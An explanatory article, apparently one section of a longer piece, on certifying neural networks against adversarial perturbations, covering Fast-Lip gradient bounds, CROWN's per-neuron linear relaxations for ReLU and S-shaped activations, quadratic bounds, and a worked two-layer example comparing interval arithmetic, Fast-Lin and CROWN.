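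The weights are fixed, so the gradient can vary over the ball only through the on/off matrices. Fast-Lip splits each of them into two parts, $\Lambda^{(k)} = \Lambda^{(k)}_a + \Lambda^{(k)}_u$. The matrix $\Lambda^{(k)}_a$ has a 1 for every neuron that is always on, and is therefore known. The matrix $\Lambda^{(k)}_u$ has an unknown entry, 0 or 1, for every unstable neuron. Neurons that are always off contribute nothing to either. (Fast-Lin's matrix $D^{(k)}$ has the same entries for the stable neurons, but gives each unstable one a compromise slope between 0 and 1.)

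With $n$ unstable neurons there are up to $2^n$ activation patterns to check, and no known efficient algorithm finds the worst one in general. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) cites a proof that finding the largest $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient is NP-complete even with one hidden layer. Fast-Lip avoids this search by bounding each component of the gradient separately.

### One hidden layer

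In a network with one hidden layer, the component of the gradient for input $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_k} = \underbrace{\sum_{r \text{ always on}} w_r W^{(1)}_{r,k}}_{C_k} \;+\; \sum_{r \text{ unstable}} \lambda_r\, w_r W^{(1)}_{r,k}, \qquad \lambda_r \in \{0, 1\}.$$

To make this as large as possible, switch on the unstable neurons whose product $w_r W^{(1)}_{r,k}$ is positive and switch off the rest. To make it as small as possible, do the opposite. If $P_k$ is the sum of the positive products and $N_k$ the sum of the negative ones, the component lies between $C_k + N_k$ and $C_k + P_k$. Its absolute value is at most

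$$v_k = \max\left(|C_k + N_k|,\; |C_k + P_k|\right),$$

and $L = \|v\|_q$ is a valid bound on the steepness.

For example, take the margin

$$g(x) = \max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2 + 4) + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2 + 0.5) - \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 0.5) - 3$$

at $x_0 = (0, 0)$, where it equals 1.5. In a ball of radius 1, the neuron $2x_1 + x_2 + 4$ is always on and the other two are unstable. The always-on neuron contributes 2 to the slope along $x_1$, and the unstable ones can add 1 or subtract 1, so this slope lies between 1 and 3. Along $x_2$, the always-on neuron contributes 1 and each unstable neuron can subtract 1, so the slope lies between $-1$ and 1. Hence $v = (3, 1)$.

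| Norm of the change | Bound $L$ | Largest true gradient norm | Certified radius | Minimum adversarial distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$ | 3.16 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 4 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

The bound is too high for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ because the two components reach their extremes under different activation patterns. A slope of 3 along $x_1$ requires the neuron with input $x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$ to be on and the one with input $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ to be off, but then the slope along $x_2$ is zero, so no input in the ball has the gradient $(3, 1)$. For $\ell_1$ changes, the dual norm is the size of the largest component, so it doesn't matter whether the other components reach their extremes at the same time.

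Weng and colleagues also describe a simpler bound, which adds the norm of the known part of the gradient to the norms of the contributions from all the unstable neurons. It is never tighter than the component-wise bound. In the example, it gives 7 for $\ell_\infty$ changes, while the component-wise bound gives 4.

### More layers

For deeper networks the algorithm repeats this step layer by layer. Let $G^{(k)}$ be the gradient of the margin with respect to the ReLU outputs of layer $k$. Then $G^{(m-1)} = w$, which is known exactly, and

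$$G^{(k-1)} = G^{(k)} \Lambda^{(k)} W^{(k)},$$

until $G^{(0)}$ is the gradient with respect to the input. After the first step, each entry $G^{(k)}_r$ is known only to lie between a lower bound $\underline{G}_r$ and an upper bound $\overline{G}_r$. The upper bound for entry $i$ of the next row is

$$\overline{G}^{(k-1)}_i = \sum_{r \text{ always on}} \max\left(\underline{G}_r W^{(k)}_{r,i},\; \overline{G}_r W^{(k)}_{r,i}\right) + \sum_{r \text{ unstable}} \max\left(0,\; \underline{G}_r W^{(k)}_{r,i},\; \overline{G}_r W^{(k)}_{r,i}\right).$$

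The zero in the second sum covers the case where the neuron is off. The lower bound uses minima instead of maxima. This is interval arithmetic applied to the gradient, and it has the usual weakness that each entry of $G^{(k)}$ can take its worst value independently, even though the entries all depend on the same later neurons.

One can also multiply the matrices in the opposite order, starting with $W^{(1)}$. Weng and colleagues derive the recursion this way but recommend working from the output side because it needs less computation. The algorithm then carries a single row with one range per neuron, instead of a range for every pair of neuron and input, which would be 784 times as many for an MNIST digit. Zhang and colleagues timed both directions on a ten-layer CIFAR network for RecurJac, their refinement of Fast-Lip. It took 10.5 seconds from the output side, while two versions that started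 from the input side took one hour and five hours. The slower versions sometimes gave slightly tighter results, since the pre-activation bounds are tightest in the early layers.

### Why depth hurts, and where Fast-Lip can win

Fast-Lip ignores how unstable a neuron is. A neuron that ranges from $-0.01$ to 1 adds very little slack in Fast-Lin, but Fast-Lip allows its slope to be 0 or 1, just as it does for a neuron that ranges from $-1$ to 1.

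Pre-activation bounds widen from layer to layer, so the last hidden layers tend to have the most unstable neurons. The recursion starts at the output and reaches these layers first. Many entries of $G^{(k)}$ then have ranges that include both positive and negative values, and terms that would cancel in the real gradient add up in the bound. Each remaining layer multiplies this excess. If all the neurons are unstable, the calculation no longer depends on $x_0$, and $L$ is a global constant.

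The measurements fit this explanation. On MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, Fast-Lip's average $\ell_\infty$ radius was 81% of Fast-Lin's with two layers, 56% with three and 32% with four. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Fast-Lip gives non-trivial certificates only for networks with fewer than four layers.

For $\ell_1$ changes in shallow networks, Fast-Lip can do better than Fast-Lin. On the two-layer MNIST network its average $\ell_1$ radius was 5.10, against 3.88 for Fast-Lin and 4.47 for linear programming. The exactness of the largest component, as in the table above, is part of the reason. The other part is that Fast-Lip's bound starts from the true margin at $x_0$, whereas Fast-Lin's includes a constant loss for each unstable neuron with a negative coefficient. An extreme case shows the effect. Take nine inputs and the margin

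$$g(x) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{9} \max(0, x_i), \qquad x_0 = 0.$$

An $\ell_1$ change of total size $\epsilon$ can raise the sum by at most $\epsilon$, so the minimum adversarial distortion is 1. No component of the gradient exceeds 1 in absolute value, so Fast-Lip certifies the full radius of 1. In Fast-Lin, every neuron has the range $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$, and its upper line is at $\epsilon/2$ even when the input hasn't changed. These nine offsets, plus another $\epsilon/2$ for the input change, reduce the margin bound to $1 - 5\epsilon$, so Fast-Lin certifies a radius of only 0.2.

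### Comparison with CLEVER and the norm product

CLEVER extrapolates from sampled gradients, and the samples may miss the steepest points. Fast-Lip considers every on/off pattern that the pre-activation bounds permit, including patterns that no sample would hit and some that no input produces. It can therefore overestimate the steepness but never underestimate it. For example, if Goodfellow's staircase with narrow ramps is built from ReLUs, Fast-Lip's bound accounts for the ramps' steep slopes however narrow they are, so the resulting radius is valid, though it may be tiny.

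Weng and colleagues write that Fast-Lip outperforms the product of the layers' norms, and their results support this for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes. For $\ell_2$ changes, the norm product sometimes certifies a larger average radius than Fast-Lip, as it did on the four-layer MNIST network (0.177 versus 0.065) and a six-layer CIFAR network (0.0108 versus 0.0033). A likely reason is that the largest singular value of a matrix reflects how its entries act together, whereas Fast-Lip bounds each entry separately. Both values of $L$ are sound, so one can compute both and use the smaller.

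### Tighter bounds since 2018

RecurJac, a later method, gives the same bound as Fast-Lip for one hidden layer but improves on it in deeper networks by using known signs. If the bounds show that $G^{(k)}_r$ is never negative, the sign of the weight determines, for any given component, whether neuron $r$ is on or off in the worst case. RecurJac fixes the neuron in that state and merges the two neighbouring weight matrices, which leaves a shallower network to bound. In tests by Zhang and colleagues with random target classes, this raised the average $\ell_\infty$ radius by 21% on a three-layer MNIST network, 27% on a four-layer one, and 63% on a four-layer network trained on adversarial examples.

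They also replaced the division by a single $L$. Near $x_0$ the steepness bound is usually smaller than at the edge of the ball, so one can add up the possible fall in the margin shell by shell:

$$g(x_0) - g(x) \;\le\; \int_0^{\epsilon} L(t)\, dt \;\le\; \epsilon\, L(\epsilon),$$

where $L(t)$ is the bound for the ball of radius $t$. In the two-input example above, neither of the unstable neurons can switch within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.25, so $L$ is 3 up to that distance and 4 beyond it. The certified radius rises from 0.375 to 0.4375.

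*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea behind Fast-Lin to the gradient itself. An unstable neuron multiplies a gradient entry $G$ by 0 or 1, so the result lies between $\min(G, 0)$ and $\max(G, 0)$. Both limits are ReLU-shaped, so straight lines can bound them, and back-substitution can carry linear functions through the gradient calculation instead of plain ranges. On a three-layer MNIST network, the average bound on the local $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant was 3,257 from the norm product, 1,091 from RecurJac and 688 from the new method. Splitting unstable neurons into their on and off cases for up to a minute reduced it to 397. The method also runs on convolutional networks, but its bounds there can be too large to certify a useful radius. For a six-layer CIFAR network, the bound was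 about 1.05 million, compared with 12.5 million using RecurJac's relaxation.

For $\ell_2$ changes, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, use semidefinite programming. This is a form of optimisation over matrices that can bound the $\ell_2$ steepness directly instead of component by component. Earlier methods of this type solved one large problem, and their bounds covered all possible inputs. Xu and Sivaranjani solve a sequence of small problems, one layer at a time, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. Like Fast-Lip, they use the input region to narrow each neuron's possible slopes. For very small regions, their bound comes close to the norm of the gradient at the centre.

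Another approach is to design the network to have a known Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that certifying an input then takes only one forward pass, because the constant is the same for every input. The difficulty is then in training the network to have margins large enough, relative to that constant, for the certified radii to be useful.

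## What does CROWN change by choosing the lines neuron by neuron?

CROWN carries bounds back to the input as Fast-Lin does, but it does not require a neuron's two bounding lines to be parallel. In a ReLU network, the slope of the lower line can therefore be chosen separately for each unstable neuron. The change also lets the method handle curved activation functions such as the sigmoid.

### The slope with the smallest area

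The upper line of an unstable neuron is already as tight as possible, because every other straight line that stays above the ReLU's graph also stays on or above this one. There is no single best lower line, since any slope $s$ between 0 and 1 is sound. The line with $s = 0$ matches the ReLU for negative $z$, and the line with $s = 1$ matches it for positive $z$. Fast-Lin's slope of $u/(u-l)$ lies between these and matches only at the origin.

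Zhang and colleagues choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the line and the ReLU. For negative $z$ the gap is $s|z|$, which adds up to a triangle of area $s\,l^2/2$. For positive $z$ the gap is $(1-s)z$, which gives a triangle of area $(1-s)\,u^2/2$. The total is

$$\frac{s\, l^2}{2} + \frac{(1-s)\, u^2}{2} \;=\; \frac{u^2}{2} - s\,\frac{u^2 - l^2}{2}.$$

This is linear in $s$, so its minimum lies at one end of the allowed range:

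$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u \ge |l|, \\ 0 & \text{if } u < |l|. \end{cases}$$

*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) proves the same result using the area of the trapezoid between the upper and lower lines. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) notes that DeepPoly, a verifier from a different research tradition, uses an equivalent rule.

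Take a neuron that ranges from $-1$ to 3. Fast-Lin's lower line has slope 0.75 and leaves an area of 1.5 below the ReLU, while CROWN's has slope 1 and leaves 0.5. In general, the region between Fast-Lin's two lines has area $u|l|$, and CROWN multiplies this by

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\min(u, |l|)}{\max(u, |l|)}\right).$$

A neuron with $u = |l|$ gains nothing, because every lower slope then leaves the same area. A very lopsided neuron gains almost half.

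In the first hidden layer, $l$ and $u$ are equally far from the neuron's value at $x_0$, so $u \ge |l|$ holds exactly when that value is zero or more. CROWN therefore gives slope 1 to the neurons that are on at $x_0$ and slope 0 to those that are off. Its lower line passes through the neuron's actual output at $x_0$, while Fast-Lin's line passes below it unless the neuron's value is zero. In deeper layers, the computed ranges are usually not centred on the value at $x_0$, so CROWN's choice of slope only approximately matches whether the neuron is on or off at $x_0$.

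### When a smaller area gives a worse bound

A margin bound depends on the height of the line at the worst input, and the area only measures the average gap. Two small examples show the difference. Let $x$ range from $-1$ to 1, and consider the margins

$$g_1(x) = \max(0,\, x + 0.2) + 0.5, \qquad g_2(x) = \max(0,\, x + 0.2) - x.$$

(An always-on neuron can supply the term $-x$.) The unstable neuron ranges from $-0.8$ to 1.2 in both, so Fast-Lin uses slope 0.6 and CROWN uses slope 1.

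| Lower slope | Bound on $g_1$ | Bound on $g_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.6 (Fast-Lin) | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| 1 (CROWN) | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.2 |

For $g_2$, CROWN's bound is exact, while Fast-Lin fails to certify the ball. For $g_1$, Fast-Lin barely certifies the ball and CROWN fails, because it chooses the worst of all the valid slopes. The linear bound on $g_1$ reaches its minimum at $x = -1$, where the neuron is off and a flat line would be exact. In $g_2$, the term $-x$ pushes the minimum towards large $x$, where the neuron is on. The area rule uses only $l$ and $u$, which are the same in both cases, so it chooses the same slope for both.

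*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) describes area-minimising lines as optimal only locally, for one neuron at a time. The rule remains a common default because it takes almost no computation to apply. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents Luna, a verifier component that runs standard CROWN by default. Luna can also tune the slopes by gradient steps, starting from CROWN's values.

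The lower slope makes no difference for neurons with a negative coefficient, because the bound uses their upper line, which is the same in Fast-Lin and CROWN. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which Fast-Lin is exact for this reason, despite unstable neurons. The network computes $x_2 - |x_1|$ from the four neurons $x_1$, $-x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$. Around the input $(0.1, 0.42)$, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.2, the first two neurons are unstable, but both have the outgoing weight $-1$. Fast-Lin and CROWN both give a lower bound of $-0.08$, which is the true minimum.

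### Two backward passes instead of one

CROWN's main theorem covers any activation function $\sigma$ for which one can find two lines per neuron. Suppose that for every neuron $r$,

$$s^L_r z + t^L_r \;\le\; \sigma(z) \;\le\; s^U_r z + t^U_r \qquad \text{whenever } l_r \le z \le u_r.$$

For an unstable ReLU, $s^U = u/(u-l)$ and $t^U = -ul/(u-l)$, while $s^L$ is 0 or 1 and $t^L = 0$. To bound output $j$ from below, start with the last row of weights, $v^{(m-1)} = W^{(m)}_{j,:}$, and repeat the following for $k = m-1, \dots, 1$:

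$$\underline{A}^{(k)}_r = \begin{cases} v^{(k)}_r\, s^L_r & \text{if } v^{(k)}_r \ge 0, \\ v^{(k)}_r\, s^U_r & \text{if } v^{(k)}_r < 0, \end{cases} \qquad v^{(k-1)} = \underline{A}^{(k)} W^{(k)},$$

$$\underline{c}^{(k)} = \sum_{v^{(k)}_r \ge 0} v^{(k)}_r\, t^L_r \;+ \sum_{v^{(k)}_r < 0} v^{(k)}_r\, t^U_r.$$

Here $v^{(k)}$ is the row of coefficients in front of the activation outputs of layer $k$, $\underline{A}^{(k)}$ is what remains in front of the pre-activation values once the lines are in place, and $\underline{c}^{(k)}$ collects the constants. At the input,

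$$f^L_j(x) = v^{(0)} x + b^{(m)}_j + \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \left(\underline{A}^{(k)} b^{(k)} + \underline{c}^{(k)}\right).$$

A second recursion, with every $L$ and $U$ on the right-hand side swapped, gives the upper bound $f^U_j$. By the theorem, $f^L_j(x) \le f_j(x) \le f^U_j(x)$ for every $x$ in the ball. The proof is the same as for Fast-Lin, and the dual norm again converts these functions into numerical bounds.

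Fast-Lin needs only one backward pass for both bounds because $s^L_r = s^U_r$, which makes the two cases in the definition of $\underline{A}^{(k)}_r$ equal. With CROWN's lines, the upper and lower bounds have separate coefficients once the backward pass reaches an unstable neuron whose slopes differ.

In Fast-Lin, the slopes of a layer are fixed once $l$ and $u$ are known. Zhu and colleagues point out that in CROWN the slopes also depend on which later neuron is being bounded, because each later neuron has its own pattern of positive and negative coefficients. They warn that this drastically increases the computation needed to bound every hidden neuron. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, however, the computation still grows as $m^2n^3$, because scaling every row of coefficients by its own slopes takes only about $n^2$ multiplications, compared with $n^3$ for the matrix product that follows.

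Measurements by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. They ran both methods on the same 100 test images, using one processor thread. The table gives the averages for $\ell_\infty$ changes and randomly chosen rival classes.

| Network | Increase in certified radius over Fast-Lin | Time, Fast-Lin | Time, CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 9% | 0.18 s | 0.17 s |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 16% | 0.78 s | 1.4 s |
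| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 21% | 1.5 s | 3.6 s |
| CIFAR, 5 layers of 2,048 | 25% | 20 s | 37 s |
| CIFAR, 6 layers of 2,048 | 27% | 28 s | 49 s |
| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 | 26% | 9.0 s | 17 s |

CROWN took roughly twice as long on most of the deeper networks, as one would expect from a second backward pass. The gain in radius was similar for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$. These are averages, so they do not show how often Fast-Lin did better on individual images.

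Zhu and colleagues note that the two methods have the same complexity when interval arithmetic supplies the pre-activation bounds, and that CROWN is then the better choice. Memory can be a problem as well as time. According to *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, CROWN's memory use grows with the largest product of two layers' widths, because the coefficient matrix has an entry for each pair of neurons. Two layers of 2,048 neurons need about 4 million entries, and two layers of 50,000 would need 2.5 billion.

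### Sigmoid, tanh and arctan

Fast-Lin relies on the ReLU consisting of two straight pieces. The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the hyperbolic tangent $\tanh z$ and the arctangent are smooth S-shaped curves that bend upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. CROWN's theorem applies to them too, given one line that bounds the curve from above and another that bounds it from below. These lines are easy to find where the curve bends only one way, because the chord (the straight line through the curve's two ends) lies on one side of it and every tangent lies on the other.

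| Range of the neuron | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| $l \ge 0$ | Tangent at any point of the range | Chord |
| $u \le 0$ | Chord | Tangent at any point of the range |
| $l < 0 < u$ | Line from the left end that touches the curve at some $d \ge 0$ | Line from the right end that touches the curve at some $d \le 0$ |

If the range crosses zero, the chord may cut through the curve, and so may a tangent chosen carelessly. The upper line therefore starts at the left end, $(l, \sigma(l))$, and touches the curve at the point $d$ where

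$$\frac{\sigma(d) - \sigma(l)}{d - l} = \sigma'(d).$$

This line is valid because it lies above the curve on both sides of zero. To the right, the curve bends downwards, so it stays below its tangent. To the left, it bends upwards, so it stays below the chord from $l$ to 0, which is below the line. The equation for $d$ can't be solved algebraically, so CROWN uses binary search. If $d$ lies beyond $u$, the chord from $l$ to $u$ is also a valid upper line, and it is tighter. CROWN constructs the lower line symmetrically.

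For example, suppose that a $\tanh$ neuron ranges from $-1$ to 2. The upper line touches the curve near $d = 0.46$ and the lower line near $d = -0.77$, which gives

$$0.582z - 0.2 \;\le\; \tanh z \;\le\; 0.816z + 0.055.$$

If the range were only $-1$ to 0.3, the upper point of contact at 0.46 would fall outside it, so the upper line would be the chord instead.

Smooth activations have no equivalent of a stable ReLU, so every neuron whose input range has any width adds some slack. Where the activation curves in only one direction over that range, halving the range cuts the slack to roughly a quarter.

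The table leaves some freedom in the choice of tangent. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) cites a proof that the tangent at the middle of the range leaves the smallest area between the line and the curve. This is because the area under a straight line equals the width of the range times the line's height at the midpoint, and no tangent above the curve can be lower there than the one that touches it there. But the same paper gives an example showing that, as with ReLU, lines that leave a larger area can lead to a narrower output range. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) makes the sigmoid's tangent lines adjustable instead of fixing them in advance.

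To test the extension, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with other activations to about the same accuracy as their ReLU networks. They left out sigmoid networks for CIFAR, which were much less accurate. On the six-layer CIFAR architecture, CROWN certified an average $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.00055 for both the $\tanh$ and the arctan network, compared with 0.00114 for the ReLU network, and took about 20% longer. Because these networks have different weights, the $\tanh$ and arctan networks may have had closer adversarial examples, so the smaller radii do not show that the lines for $\tanh$ are looser.

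Many current networks use activations such as GELU and Swish, which dip below zero before they rise and so don't fit the S-shaped scheme. Kern and colleagues give a general recipe for them. Fix any slope $\mu$ and shift a line with that slope upwards until it clears the curve. The required offset is

$$\max_{l \le z \le u}\, \left(\sigma(z) - \mu z\right),$$

and the corresponding minimum gives a lower line. For $\tanh$ and the sigmoid, the maximum is easy to compute exactly, because it must lie at an end of the range or at a point where the curve has slope $\mu$, and a formula gives these points. Where there is no such formula, the algorithm first encloses the curve between two functions made of short straight pieces and works with those. This takes 154 lines of code for a set of activations that needs 1,340 lines in an established verifier with hand-made rules for each. Together with tuning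 of the slopes, it proved up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing methods.

The theorem also extends to operations that combine two varying quantities, such as the product of two neurons. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a current verifier, handles these with McCormick envelopes, which give two linear lower bounds and two linear upper bounds. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, and the same holds for the upper bounds.

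### Quadratic bounds

A parabola can follow a bent function more closely than a line. Zhang and colleagues therefore also allow bounds with a squared term, $\eta z^2 + sz + t$. For an unstable ReLU, one valid lower curve is

$$\frac{z(z - l)}{u - l},$$

which meets the ReLU at $l$, at zero and at $u$. For a neuron that ranges from $-1$ to 1, it leaves an area of $1/6$ below the ReLU, where every straight lower line through the origin leaves $1/2$. The advantage is confined to fairly balanced neurons. For a range from $-1$ to 3, this parabola leaves about 1.17 and the straight line with slope 1 leaves only 0.5.

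In a network with one hidden layer, replacing each activation with such a curve turns the lower bound into a quadratic function of the input. Its second-order part is

$$\sum_r v_r\, \eta_r \left(W^{(1)}_{r,:}\, x\right)^2,$$

where $v_r$ is the outgoing weight of neuron $r$ and $\eta_r$ belongs to its lower curve if $v_r$ is positive and to its upper curve if $v_r$ is negative. If every product $v_r\eta_r$ is zero or more, this is a sum of squares. The function is then convex, so any local minimum over the ball is the global one. If some products are positive and others negative, the function may have several local minima. A search could stop at the wrong one and return a value above the true minimum, which would make the verifier unsound.

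Zhang and colleagues keep the problem convex by combining a quadratic lower curve, with $\eta$ positive, and a straight upper line. The quadratic version therefore doesn't tighten the bound for a neuron with a negative weight. An upper parabola that bends upwards could follow the ReLU more closely, but the negative weight would make the problem non-convex. One that bends downwards keeps the problem convex, but it lies above the straight upper line, so the bound is looser.

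Even the convex problem has no closed-form solution, whereas for linear functions the dual norm gives one. Zhang and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill and moves the point back into the ball if it has left. They report that it usually converges within a few iterations. But a search that stops slightly early returns a value just above the minimum, so a strict certificate has to allow for the remaining error.

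Quadratic bounds cause a more serious problem in deeper networks, where substitution gives a quadratic function of an earlier hidden layer's outputs, not of the input. Zhang and colleagues suggest minimising this function over the ranges of those outputs, but this treats the outputs as independent and loses the main advantage of back-substitution. Continuing to the input would mean bounding squares and products of activation outputs. If each output is at most quadratic in the layer before, the degree doubles with every layer. In their tests on small networks, the quadratic and adaptive linear versions gave the largest certified radii, but they report the quadratic version only for two-layer networks.

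Linear bounds avoid all this because a weighted sum of linear functions is still linear. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) singles out this property as the reason the procedure works. A linear function of an MNIST digit has 784 coefficients at any depth, whereas a quadratic one has more than 300,000 second-order coefficients alone. Kern and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, back-substitution computes the same bound as a linear program that uses the same two lines per neuron as constraints.

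Polynomial bounds are still used for networks that control physical systems. Khedr (2022), in *BERN-NN*, bounds ReLUs with higher-degree polynomials and reports output ranges on such controllers about half as wide as those of a tuned version of CROWN. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) finds that a higher degree represents the activation more accurately but requires more computation, because it increases the number of terms. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) proposes choosing a linear or quadratic approximation for each layer, since a linear one does not enlarge the description of the set of possible outputs.

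## Why does a loose bound in one layer weaken the final certificate?

Fast-Lin and CROWN use each layer's pre-activation bounds to choose the lines that bound its activations, then use those lines to bound the next layer. If the range computed for a neuron is wider than its true range, its lines usually lie further from the ReLU, which makes the next layer's ranges too wide as well. Some neurons in that layer may then be treated as unstable even though they are always on or always off. The error accumulates through the layers and loosens the margin bound, which then turns negative at a smaller ball size than it would with tighter ranges.

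### How slack grows and spreads

The upper line of an unstable neuron is furthest from the ReLU at $z = 0$, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the line has height

$$h = \frac{u\,|l|}{u - l}.$$

Widening the range at either end raises $h$. Doubling both $l$ and $u$ doubles $h$ and quadruples the area between the upper and lower boundaries of each relaxation below. The triangle relaxation is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between $l$ and $u$, so no pair of bounding lines can enclose a smaller area.

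| Relaxation | Area | Range −1 to 3 | Range −2.5 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | $\tfrac12 u\lvert l\rvert$ | 1.5 | 1.875 |
| CROWN | $\tfrac12 (u-l)\min(u, \lvert l\rvert)$ | 2 | 3 |
| Fast-Lin | $u\lvert l\rvert$ | 3 | 3.75 |

How much a neuron's slack matters depends on the weights that follow it. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, derives a ceiling on the total error for parallel lines such as Fast-Lin's:

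$$\min_x g(x) - \gamma^L \;\le\; \sum_{k} \; \sum_{r \text{ unstable in layer } k} \left|v^{(k)}_r\right| h^{(k)}_r.$$

Here $\gamma^L$ is the margin bound and $v^{(k)}_r$ is the coefficient of neuron $r$'s output during back-substitution. The right-hand side equals the total slack between Fast-Lin's upper and lower linear functions, which enclose the true margin. A large gap at a neuron barely loosens the bound if the neuron's coefficient is close to zero, but later weights can amplify a small gap in an early layer enough to loosen it substantially.

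Better inner bounds therefore leave fewer neurons unstable and give the remaining unstable ones tighter relaxations, as LeCates and Wu point out. The size of the benefit varies a lot. In *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), which analyses neural networks that control physical systems, replacing a simpler bounding method with CROWN reduced the number of unstable ReLUs from 126 to 53 on one benchmark and left it at 5 on another. The volume of the computed set of reachable states did not change on either benchmark, and the running time fell by 13% on the first and hardly changed on the second. Stability matters even more for verifiers that split neurons into cases. In the worst-case count in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), each ReLU that tighter bounds show to be stable halves the number of subproblems.

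Weng and colleagues ran the linear programming solver on toy networks both with Fast-Lin's hidden-layer ranges and with ranges the solver computed itself, which isolates the effect of the inner bounds. With two hidden layers, the solver's ranges raised the average $\ell_\infty$ radius from 0.0241 to 0.0246, a gain of 2%. With one hidden layer, the radius stayed at 0.0319, as expected, because first-layer ranges are already exact. These networks are too small and shallow for much slack to build up.

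### A network worked by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each is enough to show the chain at work. Write $a_i = \max(0, z_i)$ for the output of neuron $i$. The network is

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2,$$

$$z_3 = a_1 - a_2, \qquad z_4 = a_1 + a_2,$$

$$g = a_4 - a_3 + 1.9,$$

where $g$ is the margin over the only rival class. The neuron $z_4$ is a sum of two ReLU outputs and can never be negative, so $a_4 = a_1 + a_2$. If $z_3$ is positive, the margin is $(a_1 + a_2) - (a_1 - a_2) + 1.9 = 2a_2 + 1.9$. Otherwise it is $a_1 + a_2 + 1.9$. Either way it is at least 1.9, so no adversarial example exists at any distance from any input.

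In the $\ell_\infty$ ball of size 1 around $(1, 0)$, the coordinate $x_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $x_2$ between $-1$ and 1, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ both range from $-1$ to 3. The margin reaches its minimum of 1.9 at $(0, 1)$, among other points.

Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ lie in $[0, 3]$. Interval arithmetic treats them as independent, which gives $z_3 \in [-3, 3]$ and $z_4 \in [0, 6]$, so $a_3 \in [0, 3]$ and $a_4 \in [0, 6]$. The margin bound is $0 - 3 + 1.9 = -1.1$.

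**Fast-Lin.** The slope for both first-layer neurons is $3/(3+1) = 0.75$ and the gap is $h = 0.75$, so

$$0.75 z_i \;\le\; a_i \;\le\; 0.75 z_i + 0.75 \qquad (i = 1, 2).$$

For the lower bound on $z_3 = a_1 - a_2$, the first term needs the lower line and the second the upper line:

$$z_3 \ge 0.75 z_1 - 0.75 z_2 - 0.75 = 1.5 x_2 - 0.75 \ge -2.25.$$

By symmetry, $z_3 \le 2.25$. For $z_4$, the lower lines give $0.75(z_1 + z_2) = 1.5x_1 \ge 0$ and the upper lines give $1.5x_1 + 1.5 \le 4.5$. Fast-Lin therefore finds that $z_4$ is always on and $z_3$ is unstable. In the margin, $a_3$ has a negative coefficient, so it needs its upper line, which has slope 0.5 and gap 1.125:

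$$g \ge z_4 - (0.5 z_3 + 1.125) + 1.9 = 0.5 a_1 + 1.5 a_2 + 0.775.$$

Both coefficients are now positive, so the lower lines of the first layer apply:

$$g \ge 0.375 z_1 + 1.125 z_2 + 0.775 = 1.5 x_1 - 0.75 x_2 + 0.775.$$

The bound is smallest at $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, where it equals $-0.75 + 0.775 = 0.025$. This is just above zero, so Fast-Lin certifies the ball.

**CROWN.** The upper lines are the same, but since $u = 3$ exceeds $|l| = 1$, the lower lines have slope 1. The bound on $z_3$ becomes

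$$z_3 \ge z_1 - 0.75 z_2 - 0.75 = 0.25 x_1 + 1.75 x_2 - 0.75 \ge -2.5,$$

and by symmetry $z_3 \le 2.5$. For $z_4$, the lower lines give $2x_1 \ge 0$ and the upper limit is again 4.5. The upper line of $z_3$ now has a gap of 1.25, so

$$g \ge 0.5 a_1 + 1.5 a_2 + 0.65 \ge 0.5 z_1 + 1.5 z_2 + 0.65 = 2 x_1 - x_2 + 0.65.$$

At $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ this is $-0.35$, and the certificate fails.

| Ball around (1, 0) | Interval arithmetic | Fast-Lin | CROWN | True values |
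|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of $z_3$ | −3 to 3 | −2.25 to 2.25 | −2.5 to 2.5 | −2 to 2 |
| Range of $z_4$ | 0 to 6 | 0 to 4.5 | 0 to 4.5 | 0 to 4 |
| Minimum of the margin | −1.1 | 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.9 |

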